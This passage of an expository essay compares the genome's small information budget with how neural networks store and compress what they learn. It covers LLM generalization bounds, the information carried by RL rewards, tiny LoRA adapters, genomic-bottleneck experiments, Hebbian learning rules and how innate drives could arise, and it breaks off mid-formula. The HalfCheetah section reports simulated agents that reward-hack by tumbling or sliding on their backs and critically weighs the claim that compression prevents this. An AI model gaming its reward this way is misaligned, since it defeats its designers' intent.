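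For years every such guarantee for a large language model was vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful ones in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extending to models with over 800 million weights. They treated each document as one example, and the models had far more weights than there were training documents, so they had to compress the models severely. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. They counted individual tokens instead, which gave them far more examples, and obtained useful guarantees for models with up to 70 billion weights.

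Finzi and colleagues tightened the formula further and applied it to the Pythia family of models, which they compressed to 4 bits per weight. They studied "compute-optimal" models, which make the best use of a fixed amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens per weight. In their illustration, they assume 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and measure error in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits.

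The main quantity, C, is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens, which is 3 × 0.69 / 20, or roughly 1/9. The largest part of the guaranteed gap is C times the error of random guessing, ln 50,000 ≈ 11 nats, which gives 1.2 nats. The formula's handling of very bad predictions adds about 0.5, the loss from compression adds 0.1, and variation in the error adds 0.03. The gap is therefore about 1.8 nats, which brings the training error of about 2 nats up to 3.8. An error of 2 nats corresponds to uncertainty among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to uncertainty among 45, so even this pessimistic guarantee is far better than random guessing among 50,000.

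Rounding off weights is a crude way to compress a network, because the description still grows in proportion to the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues found a shorter description by encoding the training process. Two identical copies of an untrained "student" network start with the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate texts. A better-trained "teacher" network, available on one side only, selects a candidate in such a way that the selected texts follow the teacher's own statistics. The sender transmits the candidate's number, the receiver looks up the text, and both copies of the student train on it. The cost of each message is about

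KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/P(x)] bits,

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the text x. This is zero when they agree, apart from a small overhead, so the messages add up to little more than what the student still had to learn. In practice Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the messages and did not send any, because choosing the candidates would take too long.

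For compute-optimal language models, the complete description took about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models. Larger models also had shorter total descriptions than smaller ones that performed equally well. This is good evidence that what a network learns can be much simpler than its number of weights suggests. But at 1 bit per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would still need a gigabyte, 9 to 17 times the functional part of the human genome. The true figure could be lower, since the description covers everything the student learned during training, including what it later forgot. It could also be higher for a model that trains on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The description is shorter than the weights partly because recovering them from it requires repeating the training.

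More importantly, the human genome is too small to store a brain's wiring, whereas nothing forces a trained network to be simple. The networks of Morris and colleagues memorised random sequences, which have no shorter description. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description kept growing, and the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data. Gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, but it will store complicated ones if they reduce the error and the network has room for them.

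The guarantees also don't cover unfamiliar situations. They apply only when new data come from the same source as the training data, and those of Finzi and colleagues cover only predicting the next token after contexts like those in training. A model could satisfy them and still behave badly in situations absent from its training text.

### Learning from rewards

Pretraining gives the model a correction for every token. Much of today's post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, often thousands of tokens long, and receives a single reward at the end. In the simplest case, the reward is pass or fail. The usual algorithms, policy gradient methods, then make every token in a successful answer more likely and every token in a failed one less likely.

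Patel compares the information in the two kinds of signal. If a model has probability p of giving the right one-token answer, then seeing the right answer provides −log₂ p bits. Finding out only whether its own answer was right provides, on average, at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Chance of success | Seeing the right answer | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
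| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information, and almost none when the model nearly always fails. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that already succeeds fairly often, which is why pretraining comes first. Patel adds that this helps explain why reinforcement learning seems mostly to bring out abilities the model already has. One exception is the Go program AlphaGo, which discovered new strategies through reinforcement learning. It practised against itself, so its chance of winning stayed near 50%.

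Thinking Machines Lab makes the argument more formally. A policy gradient update is a direction, which depends on the model and the answer it wrote, multiplied by a single number, which depends on how the reward compared with the average. Only that number contains new information about the reward. If it can take B distinguishable values, each answer provides at most log₂ B bits, no matter how many weights the update changes. The lab cautions that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more information, for instance by also training the model to predict what it will observe.

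Reinforcement learning provides little information in total. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, at 1 bit per attempt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 5.3 million attempts, or at most about 0.7 megabytes. That is less than a tenth of even the 7.5 megabyte guess for the genes that wire the human brain. Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in this respect, since selection also depends on a single outcome for each whole individual. But selection is limited by having to store its results in a small genome, while reinforcement learning is limited by how little information it receives, which it can spread over billions of weights.

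Such training should therefore need very few adjustable weights, and experiments support this. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, replacing a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. At the smallest setting, rank 1, the addition to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For a whole model of 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines Lab counted about 3 million. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems worked as well with these 3 million numbers as with all 8 billion weights. Small additions did worse than full training in supervised training on large sets of examples, because they could not store enough information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that additions of this kind could store up to 2 bits per number,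 which is probably an underestimate. At that rate, 3 million numbers would hold 6 million bits, almost 20 times what the 320,000 attempts could supply.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They fixed almost everything about the addition in advance, using patterns already present in the model's weights and a set of random matrices, and made many layers share the same few adjustable numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, and that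 supervised training makes the model learn these too because the training signal doesn't separate them from the details that do.

The 15-point gain may overstate the result. In a second experiment in the same paper, the untrained model starts at 88% on GSM8K, which suggests that the starting score depends a good deal on the details of the test. That experiment used harder training problems and averaged scores on six sets of questions. The average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 adjustable numbers and to 55.2% when all the weights could change, so 13 numbers still produced about two-thirds of the full improvement.

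The 26 bytes describe a change to a particular model and are useless without its 7.6 billion other weights, so they don't show that the ability to reason can fit in 26 bytes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues think the necessary knowledge may already have been in the model, and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers. Two other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers, and models from the Llama family needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

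The experiments show that a tiny change is enough for most of the improvement on these tests, all of them in mathematics, but they don't show that ordinary post-training makes only tiny changes. Post-training also includes supervised examples, which carry far more information than rewards. As Patel notes, a bit from a reward may also be worth more than a bit from pretraining, because it directly concerns whether the model can do the task.

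For comparisons with animals, the proportions matter more than the exact sizes. An animal starts with a genome of at most 750 megabytes, and its cortex might then store about 12 gigabytes through which synapses it forms. A language model with 8 billion weights may store a gigabyte or more during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then adds less than a megabyte. If pretrained weights are the counterpart of the genome, the language model starts with nearly everything it will store in its weights, while a large-brained animal still has most of its learning to do.

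## What happens when an artificial network is forced through a small genome?

Ordinary training has no genomic bottleneck, but researchers can add one. They replace a network's stored weights with a much smaller set of numbers that generates the weights, a method called indirect encoding. In several experiments, networks generated from these small codes were good at a task before they had learned anything, at least when the task was simple. Zador also proposed that the bottleneck would help networks generalize, but the results on this are mixed.

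### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues used two networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one, the genomic network, stands in for the genome. Its input is a pair of labels, one for each of two neurons in the large network, and its output is the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of connected neurons produces all the large network's weights.

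Each label is a string of ones and zeros, which stand for the presence or absence of the surface proteins that guide real axons. In the digit task, each label has ten bits. An input neuron's label gives the position of its pixel in the 28 × 28 image, with five bits for each coordinate. The label of each of the 800 neurons in the middle layer is the neuron's number in binary, so neuron 300 has the label 0100101100. The genome doesn't have to store the labels, since they follow from this numbering.

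One of the genomic networks has 20 inputs (two labels of ten places), inner layers of 30 and 10 units, and a single output. With one weight per connection and one adjustable constant per unit, it contains

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 numbers.

These 951 numbers generate all 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights between the pixels and the middle layer. They can produce only weights that depend on the labels in a fairly regular way. It was not obvious in advance that a network with such weights could recognise digits.

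The aim is a large network that makes few errors before it has learned anything, generated by as small a genome as possible. For a genome G, this means minimising

J(G) = E₀(G) + λH(G),

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training, H is the amount of information in the genome, and λ is a positive number that sets how much extra error is acceptable for a smaller genome. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues used the count of numbers in the genomic network as a substitute for H. They chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could at that size.

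They trained the two networks in alternation:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on its task. In the digit task, each round of training used 10,000 images.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the genomic network's approximation, which loses any detail that the small network could not capture.
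4. Train the large network again from this new starting point, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

At the end, the genomic network generates the weights once more, and the large network tries the task on new examples without further training.

When the method was applied to a deeper network of nine layers, the untrained genomic network generated such poor weights that the large network could not learn from them at all. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore mixed the generated weights with the trained ones, giving the trained weights a share of e⁻ⁿᐟ²⁰ in round n. That share is 37% in round 20 and less than 1% by round 100, so the generated weights gradually replaced the trained ones.

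### Skill before learning

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. A network with random weights gets 10% of them right, no better than guessing, and full training raises this to 98%. A harder test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, cars and airplanes. The large network for the photographs was the nine-layer one.

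| Task | Numbers in the genome | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (636,010 numbers uncompressed) | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | |
| | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | |
| Photographs (1,369,738 numbers uncompressed) | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | |
| | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | |

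Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether the genomic network had found only a suitable range of sizes for the weights. They shuffled the generated weights among the connections of the digit network, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the arrangement was essential. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than usual, so the genome had also encoded a good range of sizes.

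Compression also changed how the network recognised digits. Units in the uncompressed network responded to shapes like whole numerals, while those in the compressed network resembled detectors for edges at particular angles, which are useful for recognising many kinds of image.

The photograph network was harder to compress than the digit network. With a genome 322 times smaller than the network, the digit network lost only 4 percentage points of accuracy, while the photograph network lost 33 with a genome 361 times smaller. The inherited skill did not make later learning faster. A compressed network that started at 76% accuracy improved at the same pace as an ordinary network that had reached 76% through training.

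Networks that learned to play two Atari games, BeamRider and Space Invaders, by reinforcement learning could be compressed further. The BeamRider network had 3.3 million weights and kept nearly all of its trained score when compressed up to about 3,500-fold, to fewer than 1,000 numbers. Results for Space Invaders were similar at compressions of up to 2,855-fold. But training only doubled the score of an untrained network in BeamRider, so the score was a coarse measure of a genome's quality.

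Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, modelled the surface proteins more directly. Each neuron carries some amount of each of G genes, and a table O records how strongly each pair of genes interacts. If X is the table of gene amounts, the weights are

W = XOXᵀ.

For example, one neuron might carry 1 unit of gene A and another 2 units of gene B. If the interaction between A and B is 0.5, the weight between these neurons is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. After each batch of examples, the computer corrects X and O and uses them to generate new weights, which replace the old ones.

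This gives little compression when the genome has to list the gene amounts for every neuron separately. A simple digit classifier needed 9 genes to reach its full accuracy of 93%, and by then the code was 90% as long as the list of weights. The compression came from placing the neurons on a grid and letting each gene form a bell-shaped patch across it. A patch takes three numbers, two for its centre and one for its width, however many neurons it covers. With ten genes and two layers of neurons, the code has 10² + 3 × 10 × 2 = 160 numbers. A code of about this size produced a network with more than 600,000 weights that recognised over 80% of digits, a compression of roughly 4,000-fold.

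But an encoding with no biological basis compressed this network equally well. It multiplies a small table of learned numbers by a large table of fixed random ones. Spatial genes beat the random encoding only in a simpler network with a single layer of weights, and mainly when the code was very short. The extreme compression of the larger network may therefore be due more to how easy digits are to recognize than to the value of genetic wiring rules.

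### New tasks and new conditions

Zador's proposal predicts that rules short enough for the genome should capture what many tasks have in common. Shuvaev and colleagues first tested this by using a genome trained on digits to initialise a network that then learned Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. The network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suggest that digits are so simple that even a compressed network can specialise in them without learning anything general about images.

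Transfer from the colour photographs to photographs of house numbers worked better. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the house numbers to learn them, while one that started with all the weights from the photograph task needed a single pass. A network generated by the genome did just as well, even though the genome passed on 92 times fewer numbers than the full set of weights. Compression had kept everything useful for the new task, but its only advantage over copying the weights at this point was size.

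The compressed version had an advantage when the researchers transferred only some of the layers and started the rest at random. With only the layer nearest the image transferred, it reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. It also learned faster when they transferred the first two layers. These layers detect simple features that both tasks share, and compression seems to have removed details specific to the first task. Transferring the last two layers in compressed form made learning slower than starting at random. Those layers combine features into categories such as "cat", which don't help with reading house numbers. This slowdown was measured against random weights, not uncompressed copies of the same layers, so it probably came from what the layers contained rather than from compression.

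Different wiring rules also gave a different result for transfer between digits and clothing. In *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, an early version of the work on spatial genes, Barabási and Beynon (2021) trained a network on one collection of images, froze its first layer of weights, and then trained only the second layer on the other collection. When the first collection was clothing, an ordinary network got less than 70% of digits right, compared with 80% to 90% for a network with spatial genes and over 90% for a network trained only on digits. When the first collection was digits, the ordinary network got less than 65% of clothing right and the network with spatial genes got 75% to 80%.

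This doesn't directly contradict the failure that Shuvaev and colleagues reported, because they let all the weights change and measured the speed of learning. Not all of the improvement came from compression. Barabási and Beynon also froze first layers generated from random, untrained spatial genes, and these did better than the ordinary network's trained layer. Spatial genes give neighbouring neurons similar connections, which suits images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Some of the benefit therefore came from this built-in assumption about space. The trained spatial genes did better still, so training had also added something general.

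A short code can also help a network learn better if the training selects for learning ability. In a test called Omniglot, a network is given one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, makes two small adjustments to its weights, and must then recognise new examples of the same characters. Barabási and colleagues trained their wiring rules on how well the network did after these adjustments. They used about 1,200 characters for training and about 400 others for testing.

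| Encoding | Compression | Best accuracy on new characters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained directly | none | 89.5% |
| Separate gene amounts for each neuron | 10-fold | 90.5% |
| Separate gene amounts for each neuron | 25-fold | 89.3% |
| Spatial genes | 500-fold | 86.1% |
| Spatial genes | 1,000-fold | 83.2% |

Mild compression improved the best accuracy by one percentage point, and strong compression reduced it. The directly trained network reached its best accuracy sooner. With further training, it fitted the training characters too closely and got worse on new ones, while the compressed networks did not. Stopping training early avoids most of this loss of accuracy, so the practical gain from compression is small.

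Image-recognition networks have long used a simple wiring rule. In a convolutional network, a group of neurons applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the network stores that set only once. Barabási and colleagues removed this sharing from a classic design called LeNet-5, which increased the network's size from 61,706 numbers to 423,038. They then used spatial genes to reduce it to 61,706 again. On colour photographs, the version with spatial genes scored 52.5% and the original 50.6%. On digits, a version with 29,457 numbers scored 96.7%, about 2 points below the original. Wiring rules learned from data can therefore come close to one that engineers designed by hand, and occasionally do better.

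*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, trained networks to read a stream of ones and zeros and answer questions about the last few, such as whether their sum was odd or even. Each time the network must remember one more digit, it gains another copy of the same module of neurons, and only the final readout and the connections between modules need further training. With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules has 80² = 6,400 weights, so a network that handles 40 digits has about 240,000 of them. If these weights are trained directly, the number of trainable values grows in proportion to the length of the memory. When a small network generated each weight from the positions of the module and the two neurons it connects, that number stayed almost constant.

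The generated weights were much more regular than directly trained ones. The patterns of links from one module to the next were similar throughout the network, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. When Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the weights, small networks with generated weights also kept more of their accuracy, although the advantage faded in modules of 60 or more neurons. They added the same absolute amount of noise to both kinds of network, even though the weights differed in size between the two. If the generated weights were larger, the noise was proportionally smaller, which alone could explain some of the robustness. They did not test whether the generated networks transferred better to a new task.

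### The cheetah that stopped tumbling

The result most relevant to AI safety comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that Shuvaev and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Its network takes in 17 numbers describing its body's position and movement, and outputs six forces for the joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort. The network has only 6,092 adjustable numbers, about a hundredth as many as the digit network.

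An untrained HalfCheetah flails on the spot. After several thousand attempts, an uncompressed network sometimes learns to make it run normally, but more often the HalfCheetah tumbles along on its head or flips over and slides on its back. These methods often earn about as much reward as running. Researchers call it reward hacking when a network obtains reward in a way the designers did not intend.

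Shuvaev and colleagues then compressed the network 4.9-fold, to about 1,240 numbers. On its first attempt, the resulting animal moved forward nearly as well as one with a fully trained network, and greater compression reduced the score only modestly. They report that the compressed networks learned only conventional ways of moving, without tumbling or flipping, and conclude that the bottleneck had discouraged reward hacking.

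To test how well each solution carried over to new conditions, they increased gravity by 50%. The compressed network did poorly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. The fully trained uncompressed network learned much more slowly in the same gravity. Their explanation is that tumbling works badly in stronger gravity, so the animal has to unlearn it before it can learn anything better.

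The result is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The learning curves come from four training runs of each kind, and Shuvaev and colleagues do not report how many networks tumbled. Suppose the claim about normal running rests on four compressed networks. If half of all uncompressed networks tumble, all four would run normally by chance one time in 16. If three-quarters tumble, that would happen one time in 256. Without the actual rate, readers cannot tell how surprising the result is.

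The cause is also uncertain. The genomic network repeatedly replaced the compressed networks' weights with approximations. This disturbance might have moved them away from fragile solutions such as tumbling even without a small genome. A control could disturb uncompressed networks in the same way without limiting their complexity. Similarly, the faster adaptation to gravity may result from running normally, not from compression. One could test this by comparing the compressed networks only with uncompressed networks that had learned to run normally.

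Even if compression was the cause, it favoured normal running because that was easier to encode. The genomic network had no information about what the designers preferred. In another task, the unintended solution might be easier to encode, and a bottleneck would then favour reward hacking. A 4.9-fold compression of a tiny network that controls six joints is also weak evidence about how trained values would generalize.

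### Compressing the rules for learning

An animal's genome specifies how its synapses change with experience as well as how they start out. Several researchers have therefore applied a bottleneck to learning rules. They mostly use Hebbian rules, in which the change to a connection depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. A common form is

Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D),

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is that of the receiving neuron, and η, A, B, C and D are fixed for the animal's lifetime. If A is positive and B, C and D are zero, the connection grows stronger whenever both neurons are active together. The network starts each life with random weights, so any skill it acquires must come from these rules.

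In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Tonelli and Mouret (2013) evolved neural networks that could learn which actions brought a reward. They compared a direct encoding with two that imitated biological development, and their results suggest that the developmental encodings could improve the networks' ability to learn.

Later work made the rules more powerful but gave each connection its own rule. Najarro and Risi (2020) described a system in which each connection had five inherited numbers, so the genome was five times as large as the wiring it shaped. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) suspected that such a genome recorded a specific solution for each connection rather than a general method of learning. They predicted that a network in which many connections shared a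 few rules would cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

The experiments used a simulated racing car and a four-legged walker, each in five versions. The road could be more or less slippery, or a force could push the car sideways. The walker could have a damaged leg or longer legs. The rules were trained on four versions and tested on the fifth.

| Walker | Distance on the standard body | Distance on an unfamiliar body (long front legs) |
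|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no learning during life | 1,545 | 202 |
| A separate rule for each connection | 928 | 364 |
| One rule for every 128 connections | 0 | 0 |

With separate rules, the walker covered less distance than with fixed weights on the standard body but more on the unfamiliar one, where results varied widely. With shared rules, it did not learn to walk, and the car failed in the same way. Other degrees of sharing, from one rule per 32 connections to a single rule for the whole network, did no better on the standard body.

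Palm and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the hypothesis. But the shared rules failed even on the bodies used in training, so the experiment could not test generalization. They traced the failure to the search, which had to assign a rule to each connection while still working out the rules, though each was of little use without the other. The assignments hardly changed from their starting values. A different optimization method raised the distance on the standard body to 555, still well below the 928 for separate rules.

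Their method also reduced the number of rules without reducing the size of the genome. For every connection, it stored a score for each possible rule. With 10,000 connections and 100 rules, that would be a million scores, far more than the 50,000 numbers needed to give every connection its own rule. Palm and colleagues say they wanted to limit the number of rules, not the number of bits, so the experiment does not test a small genome in Zador's sense.

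In closely related work, Pedersen and Risi (2021) avoided the problem with the search by starting with a separate rule for each connection. According to Palm and colleagues, this method then repeatedly merged similar rules and retrained the network with those that remained. This greatly reduced the number of rules and, as Palm and colleagues had predicted, improved performance in environments not used in training.

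Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, made the genome itself smaller by attaching the rules to neurons instead of connections. For each connection, A is the product of one number from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron, and B, C and D are calculated the same way. Between two layers of 100 neurons each, a separate rule for each connection would require 4 × 100 × 100 = 40,000 numbers, while this scheme requires 4 × (100 + 100) = 800.

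The network was tested in randomly generated mazes. It sees only the squares immediately around it and has eight attempts at each maze, so it must retain what it learned on earlier attempts. With 1,347 inherited numbers, it did better in the larger mazes than a standard network with short-term memory and over 20,000 inherited numbers, but slightly worse in the smallest mazes. It also did better than a network of the same size whose genome gave each connection its own rule.

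Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for that last result. A larger genome is harder to search, and it may need more training mazes to avoid specialising in the ones it has seen. However, the standard network may have done worse because its capacity to learn was too limited, rather than because its genome was too large, since its weights stay fixed during its lifetime and only its short-term memory changes.

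Networks with even smaller genomes, of about 700 or 800 inherited numbers, did much worse, though they also had fewer connections to learn with. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small genome is useful only within limits. They also tried their own version of Pedersen and Risi's merging method, which reduced 20,224 rules to 1,144. This version did worse than their scheme in the small and medium mazes, but it was not a full test of the earlier method because they merged the rules only once, whereas Pedersen and Risi merged them repeatedly.

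### How closely do these experiments resemble evolution?

The Shuvaev, Barabási and Hamidi teams all used gradient descent to improve the genome. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each number in the genome, which natural selection does not do. These experiments show that short codes for useful networks exist, but not that evolution could find them.

Palm and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used a search more like evolution, which makes many slightly different copies of a genome, measures how well each performs over a lifetime, and moves the next generation towards the more successful copies. Wang and colleagues evaluated 360 genomes in each generation for at least 15,000 generations. Their success shows that such a search can find a compact set of learning rules, but the failure of Palm and colleagues shows that this depends heavily on how the genome represents the rules.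 Even with gradient descent, Hamidi and colleagues found that some of the networks they generated from compact codes took much longer than others to start learning, depending on the random starting values.

In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, the genome also inherits what the large network has learned. In each round, the large network trains on the task, and the genomic network then learns to approximate the trained weights. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and animals do not inherit brain wiring this way.

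Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the overall effect is similar to that of ordinary evolution, because of the Baldwin effect. If animals that learn a behaviour quickly survive more often, selection will favour those that need less and less practice, until the behaviour is innate, as if the genome had copied what the animals learned. The final result may be similar, but selection would take far longer to reach it than a method that copies trained weights 500 times. Barabási and colleagues avoid copying learned weights in their basic method, because they discard the weights after each batch and change only the wiring rules.

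The networks are also tiny, and they were compressed far less than the human cortex, whose ratio is roughly 170,000-fold. The strongest compression in these experiments was about 4,000-fold, and HalfCheetah's was only 4.9-fold. Networks this small could not reach the brain's ratio, because a digit network compressed 170,000-fold would have a genome of fewer than four numbers.

The ratio can rise as networks grow, because the genomic network does not have to grow in proportion. Each neuron needs a different binary label, and doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. For the 10¹⁰ neurons of the cortex, 34 digits would be enough, so a genomic network with 68 inputs could assign a weight to any pair of them. This shows that a small code can address a brain-sized network, but not that it could wire one usefully. Shuvaev and colleagues also report excellent compression on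 two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K and Caltech-256, but these are still image-recognition tasks, which are far narrower than the range of behaviour an animal needs.

A genome, though, needs to specify only a brain that works well enough for the animal to survive and learn, without reproducing the adult cortex. The Omniglot and maze experiments, which measure what a network can learn from its starting point, are closer to this situation than experiments that measure how much of a finished network a small code can reproduce.

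Constraints other than a small genome can also improve generalization. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) simulated the evolution of developmental organisation and found that selecting for weak or sparse connections helped evolution produce forms that generalized. Noisy environments had much the same effect as selecting for weak connections. Engineers have long applied similar penalties to the weights of directly trained networks, and ordinary training already has some bias toward simplicity. To find out whether a small genome has a benefit of its own, researchers would have to compare it with these other constraints as well as with unconstrained training.

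## How can a small genome give an animal its drives?

In the compression experiments, researchers supplied the goal by grading a network on the digits it recognised or rewarding a simulated cheetah for moving forward. Nobody does this for an animal, so its genome also has to produce its evolved drives, which are inherited sources of motivation such as hunger, fear and the wish for company. Hunger seems fairly easy to explain, because the body can measure its own reserves. Social drives are harder. People care about their friends and their status, but a newborn has neither concept, and its genome doesn't change when it learns them.

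### Why learned concepts have no fixed address

Alex Turner, then an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described this problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The AI's neural network will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which units will encode it, or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads the network's estimate of how many trees exist.

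Turner argues that the same obstacle applies to the genome. A person's idea of death forms during childhood, in neurons whose location the genome can't specify in advance, so no gene can encode a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear. He says the same of circuits for noticing that someone has higher status, that one could cheat on a partner, or that money has already been spent. Sensory signals are different because the nerve cells that carry them are in predictable places. A circuit wired to the eye could therefore respond to cute faces by releasing a reward. He infers that most human values and biases come from fairly simple innate machinery combined with learning.

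Genome size matters only indirectly. A genome large enough to wire in the complete concept of a friend would also determine which neurons represent it. A small genome has to leave most concepts to learning, and the neurons that will represent a learned concept aren't fixed in advance. Adding a few megabytes for drives would not help, because they could not specify the right neurons.

Perhaps concepts form in predictable places in practice. Detectors for edges form in one part of the visual cortex, detectors for shapes form nearby, and the concept of a person might reliably form at some position relative to both. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would fail in them, yet they care about other people. This is a strong argument against fixed locations, but it doesn't rule out other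 mechanisms.

He put the chance that evolution had found one for detecting thoughts about people below 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave 8% to the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. He later lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's 1950s critique of claims about instinct. Lehrman cited evidence that a chick's pecking, which Konrad Lorenz had called innate, develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. The percentages are his own judgement and do not come from data.

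Critics in the discussion under the article proposed ways around the obstacle. One suggested that the genome could identify a concept by examples. It might encode a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, select whichever neuron responded most strongly to all of them. The critic called this only an intuition, but thought something similar could work for death, which follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other animals unable to act. Turner accepted that such schemes were possible in principle but doubted that they would work in a real brain, partly because children also have to learn the concepts of illness and unconsciousness. Another participant added that children often have to be told that death is bad, which would be strange if they had an innate aversion that took effect once they formed the concept. People can also dislike death simply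 because it would prevent everything else they want.

Another critic proposed a test that doesn't depend on the mechanism. If a gene changed how its carriers thought about seeking power and had no other effect, the genome would have fine control over that attitude. It would be hard to show that the gene did nothing else. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope don't deny that genes influence such attitudes, but they want to know how, because an indirect method that works for the genome might also work for engineers who can't read an AI's concepts.

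The most damaging objection is that animals sought food, avoided danger and found mates long before any had a large cortex, so the genome already specified circuits for these goals. The cortex receives signals from these circuits as sensations of the body's state, such as hunger or a racing heart, and learns to predict them. As new ideas form, they therefore become tied to the old circuits. Merely imagining an armed and threatening stranger can set off the bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his article should have discussed this, but asked what evidence showed that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

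### A part that steers and a part that learns

Byrnes, who compares the genome with the code that trains a network, has proposed a more detailed mechanism of this kind. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. The learning part includes the cortex, the striatum (a region beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions), the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its general layout and learning rules are innate, but its outputs become useful only through experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and instincts that the genome specifies, and sends the learning part rewards and other training signals.

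The division explains why the brain processes vision twice. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a bird about to strike, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. Byrnes argues that this circuit can't get its information from the visual cortex, because although the cortex may learn to represent expanding dark shapes, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The detector has to be in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem whose wiring is mostly innate. The visual cortex is useful for patterns too specific for evolution to have produced a detector for them, such as the appearance of an individual tree. Smell is also processed twice in a similar way, even in fruit flies.

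An innate circuit also needs a way to respond to ideas that exist only in the learning part. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* (2025). Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many learned neurons and learns to predict one signal from the steering part, such as the signal for goosebumps, crying or flight. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence.

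A simple rule that behaves this way is

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

change in wᵢ = η × (signal − prediction) × xᵢ,

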